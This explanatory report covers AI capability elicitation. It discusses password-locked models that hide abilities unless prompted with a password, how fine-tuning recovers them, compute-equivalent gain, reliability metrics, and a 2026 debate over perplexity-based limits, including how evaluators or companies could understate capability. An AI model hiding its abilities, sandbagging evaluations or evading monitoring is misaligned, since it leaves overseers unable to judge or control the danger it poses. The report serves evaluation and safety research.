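*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow part of the subject. Reinforcement learning also often worked if the researchers could judge the quality of the answers, but it was less reliable.

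*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it runs. It tested them on password-locked models and on a new kind of model whose hidden abilities are harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities of the new kind. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

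If a model fails to write a certain kind of program when testers use only prompts, that is weak evidence that it can't. Fine-tuning would be a stronger test, but it requires access to the weights or to a training service, which outside testers may not have. A report of a negative result should therefore say what access the testers had.

Password-locked models are artificial, and natural failures of elicitation may be easier or harder to fix. But Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model without a password when they nearly doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score by training it on seven problems.

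Fine-tuning an ordinary model can also teach it something new, so a tester may not know whether the model already had the ability being tested. This matters less in a safety test if attackers could fine-tune the model too. If they could not, a score after fine-tuning may overstate the danger.

### How the AI Security Institute elicits abilities

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the approach of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's researchers try prompts that encourage planning, tools such as a command line or Python, and choosing from several answers. They also try groups of model copies that criticise one another's work, and agent scaffolds, which are programs that guide a model through repeated attempts and decisions.

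The protocol is a checklist for these experiments. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot. They fix obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also guard against leaks of test data and report the methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

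Testers can always try another technique, so they need some way to decide how much effort is enough. The AI Security Institute relates elicitation to the people who might misuse a model, who differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A result from a simple prompt gives some indication of what a novice could do, while a result from a system of many cooperating agents better indicates what a well-funded group could do.

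The institute also suggests that heavy elicitation today may show what models will do with less effort in future. On MATH, for example, Code Interpreter needed 16 solutions per problem to reach 84.3% in 2023, and o1-preview scored 85.5% with one attempt the following year. This is only one case, picked in hindsight, and o1-preview wrote a much longer chain of thought.

### Compute-equivalent gain

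A ten-point gain on MATH is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Epoch AI later applied it to reasoning models.

Let C be a model's training compute, and C′ the training compute that would raise the score as much as some enhancement does, such as a tool or a better prompt. Then

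Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The definition assumes that each model makes the best use of its training compute and that all of them belong to one family.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements into five kinds. Their categories are broader than elicitation, because they include fine-tuning that changes a model's weights.

| Kind | Example | Test | Gain | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
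| Tool use | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Mathematics, facts and dates | over 20 | 0.1% of training compute |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | GSM8K | about 9 | up to 10 times the compute per answer |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible actions | Programming | over 10 | about 80 times the compute per answer |
| Solution choice | A trained verifier that ranks 100 solutions | GSM8K | over 26 | 0.05% of training compute, 200 times the compute per answer |
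| Data | Minerva's training on mathematical text | MATH | over 67 | about 10% of training compute |

The compute gain from an enhancement was estimated from published results rather than new experiments, by finding a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. On MATH, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1%, while the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, without the mathematical training, scored 8.8%. All sizes of PaLM had trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger model had used about 540/8, or 67, times as much compute. Because it still scored lower, matching Minerva would have taken even more compute, so the gain is more than 67-fold.

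The paper gets an exact figure instead of a lower bound by assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. PaLM's score rose from 1.5% to 8.8% over the 67-fold increase in compute, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. Minerva's lead of 12.6 points over the smallest PaLM is then equivalent to just over three tenfold increases, or roughly 1,400 times the compute. With majority voting, the lead grows to 23.9 points, which corresponds to about a million times the compute. The paper's own estimates are 1,700 and 1.2 million times.

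Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and doubt that a straight line is the right fit. PaLM's scores on MATH were so low that a huge increase in size added only a few points, and dividing by that shallow slope gives an enormous number. The 2021 projection of 10^35 parameters had the same weakness. A large estimated gain can mean either that an enhancement is powerful or that extra training barely helps on that test.

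The other figures also call for caution, because researchers may have picked tests that favor their methods, and a gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one. Most enhancements also help with a narrower range of tasks than more pretraining does. Even so, most of those in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training.

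Cheap enhancements are a problem for safety tests because people can add them after a model's release. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but many can write a better scaffold. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, meaning that safeguards start when a model's measured ability is still somewhat below the level considered dangerous. As a rough illustration, on Epoch AI's trend for the science test GPQA Diamond, enhancements that help as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would add about 8 to 16 points, so a buffer on that test would have to be at least that wide.

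### Scores that overstate ordinary use

Someone who asks a chatbot a question once gets none of the extra attempts, tools or reward models used to get the highest published scores. Even a pass@1 score can overstate the model's reliability for a user who needs it to be right every time.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on tasks that most people find easy. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts are grouped into families of four closely related tasks. The researchers counted a family as reliably solved only if every attempt at all four tasks succeeded.

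The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five scored 100% when they needed only one success in repeated attempts. Across all 18 models, this last score exceeded the stricter one by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

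These figures don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers were deliberately collecting weak spots. To get into the test, an original prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts, and the failure had to look absurd to a person. The results do show that a model can have an ability and not use it every time.

A hypothetical model that solves each problem on 80% of attempts scores 80% on pass@1. So does one that always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest.

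| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of four attempts correct | 99.8% | 80% |
| All four attempts correct | 41% | 80% |

Model A is better for someone who can check each answer and try again, and Model B for someone who has to rely on every answer and knows which problems to avoid. The last row of the table shows pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed.

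The right settings therefore depend on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Settings | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Could a determined attacker get this from the model? | Fine-tuning, tools and attempts that match the attacker's resources | pass@k, if the attacker can recognise a success |
| How good an answer can a system built on the model give? | Tools and many samples, with the cost stated | Majority voting or best-of-N |
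| What will an ordinary user get? | The product's usual prompt and settings | pass@1, averaged over several runs |
| Can the model do the task without supervision? | The settings planned for that use | pass^k |

A developer can report all four figures without contradiction. Problems arise when the developer uses the figure for one question to answer another, for example by citing a pass@1 score from a default prompt to claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

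### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that involves no problems to solve and so avoids most choices about elicitation. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p_t to the actual token at position t, then over N tokens

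Loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_t

Perplexity = e^Loss

A model that always gave the actual token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions lower both numbers. Measuring them requires no worked examples, tools, voting or answer grader, and researchers do it on the base model, before any reinforcement learning.

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not go past a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be. OpenAI also published figures for its own models, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest ones. Stanciuc calls these perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so they must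 be losses.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

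| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Scores on MATH support Kaplan's objection, since o1 scored 34.5 points higher than GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests, though the two models have nearly the same loss. The similar losses suggest, but don't prove, that they share a base model.

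According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also argued that a company could make its model's loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, but it could still be very capable.

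Kaplan's remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules that a model trains on, and says flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov fitted a linear formula to data on 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts each model's capability score from its release date and its base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for leading private models,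 a limit on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under such a limit would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

Perplexity is also difficult to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it depends on the text and on how a model divides the text into tokens. A token that covers more characters is harder to predict, so a model with longer tokens can have a higher loss per token without being a worse predictor. Ivanov corrected for this and used the same texts for every model, but OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data. Mowshowitz still considers perplexity useful for following one company's progress.

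Neither Kaplan nor Pachocki is neutral, since a limit on pretraining would affect their companies differently. But the evidence that loss does not capture a large part of recent progress is strong, and much of it comes from OpenAI's own figures. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Results on the first two depend on elicitation, so a company could stay under a limit on capability scores by testing with a poor prompt or a small token budget.

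### What to report with a score

The experiments on MATH suggest a short list of details that should accompany any score:

- the exact model, and whether the tester trained it further
- the test set, the number of problems and any check for contamination
- the prompt, including worked examples, and any tools or scaffold
- the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on tokens
- the number of attempts and the rule for choosing or averaging answers
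- the grader and the margin of error
- the cost, in tokens or money
- for a claim that an ability is absent, the techniques that failed and the access the testers had

DeepSeek disclosed most of this for R1's 97.3% on MATH-500, including the prompt, the temperature, the token limit, the number of answers it averaged and its contamination filter. A reader can therefore tell that 97.3% estimates how often a single long answer is correct, and that a score with a much shorter token limit isn't comparable. With 500 problems, the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way.

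OpenAI reported o1's score of 94.8% without token counts, so readers can't tell whether o1 used more or less computation than R1 to reach a similar score.
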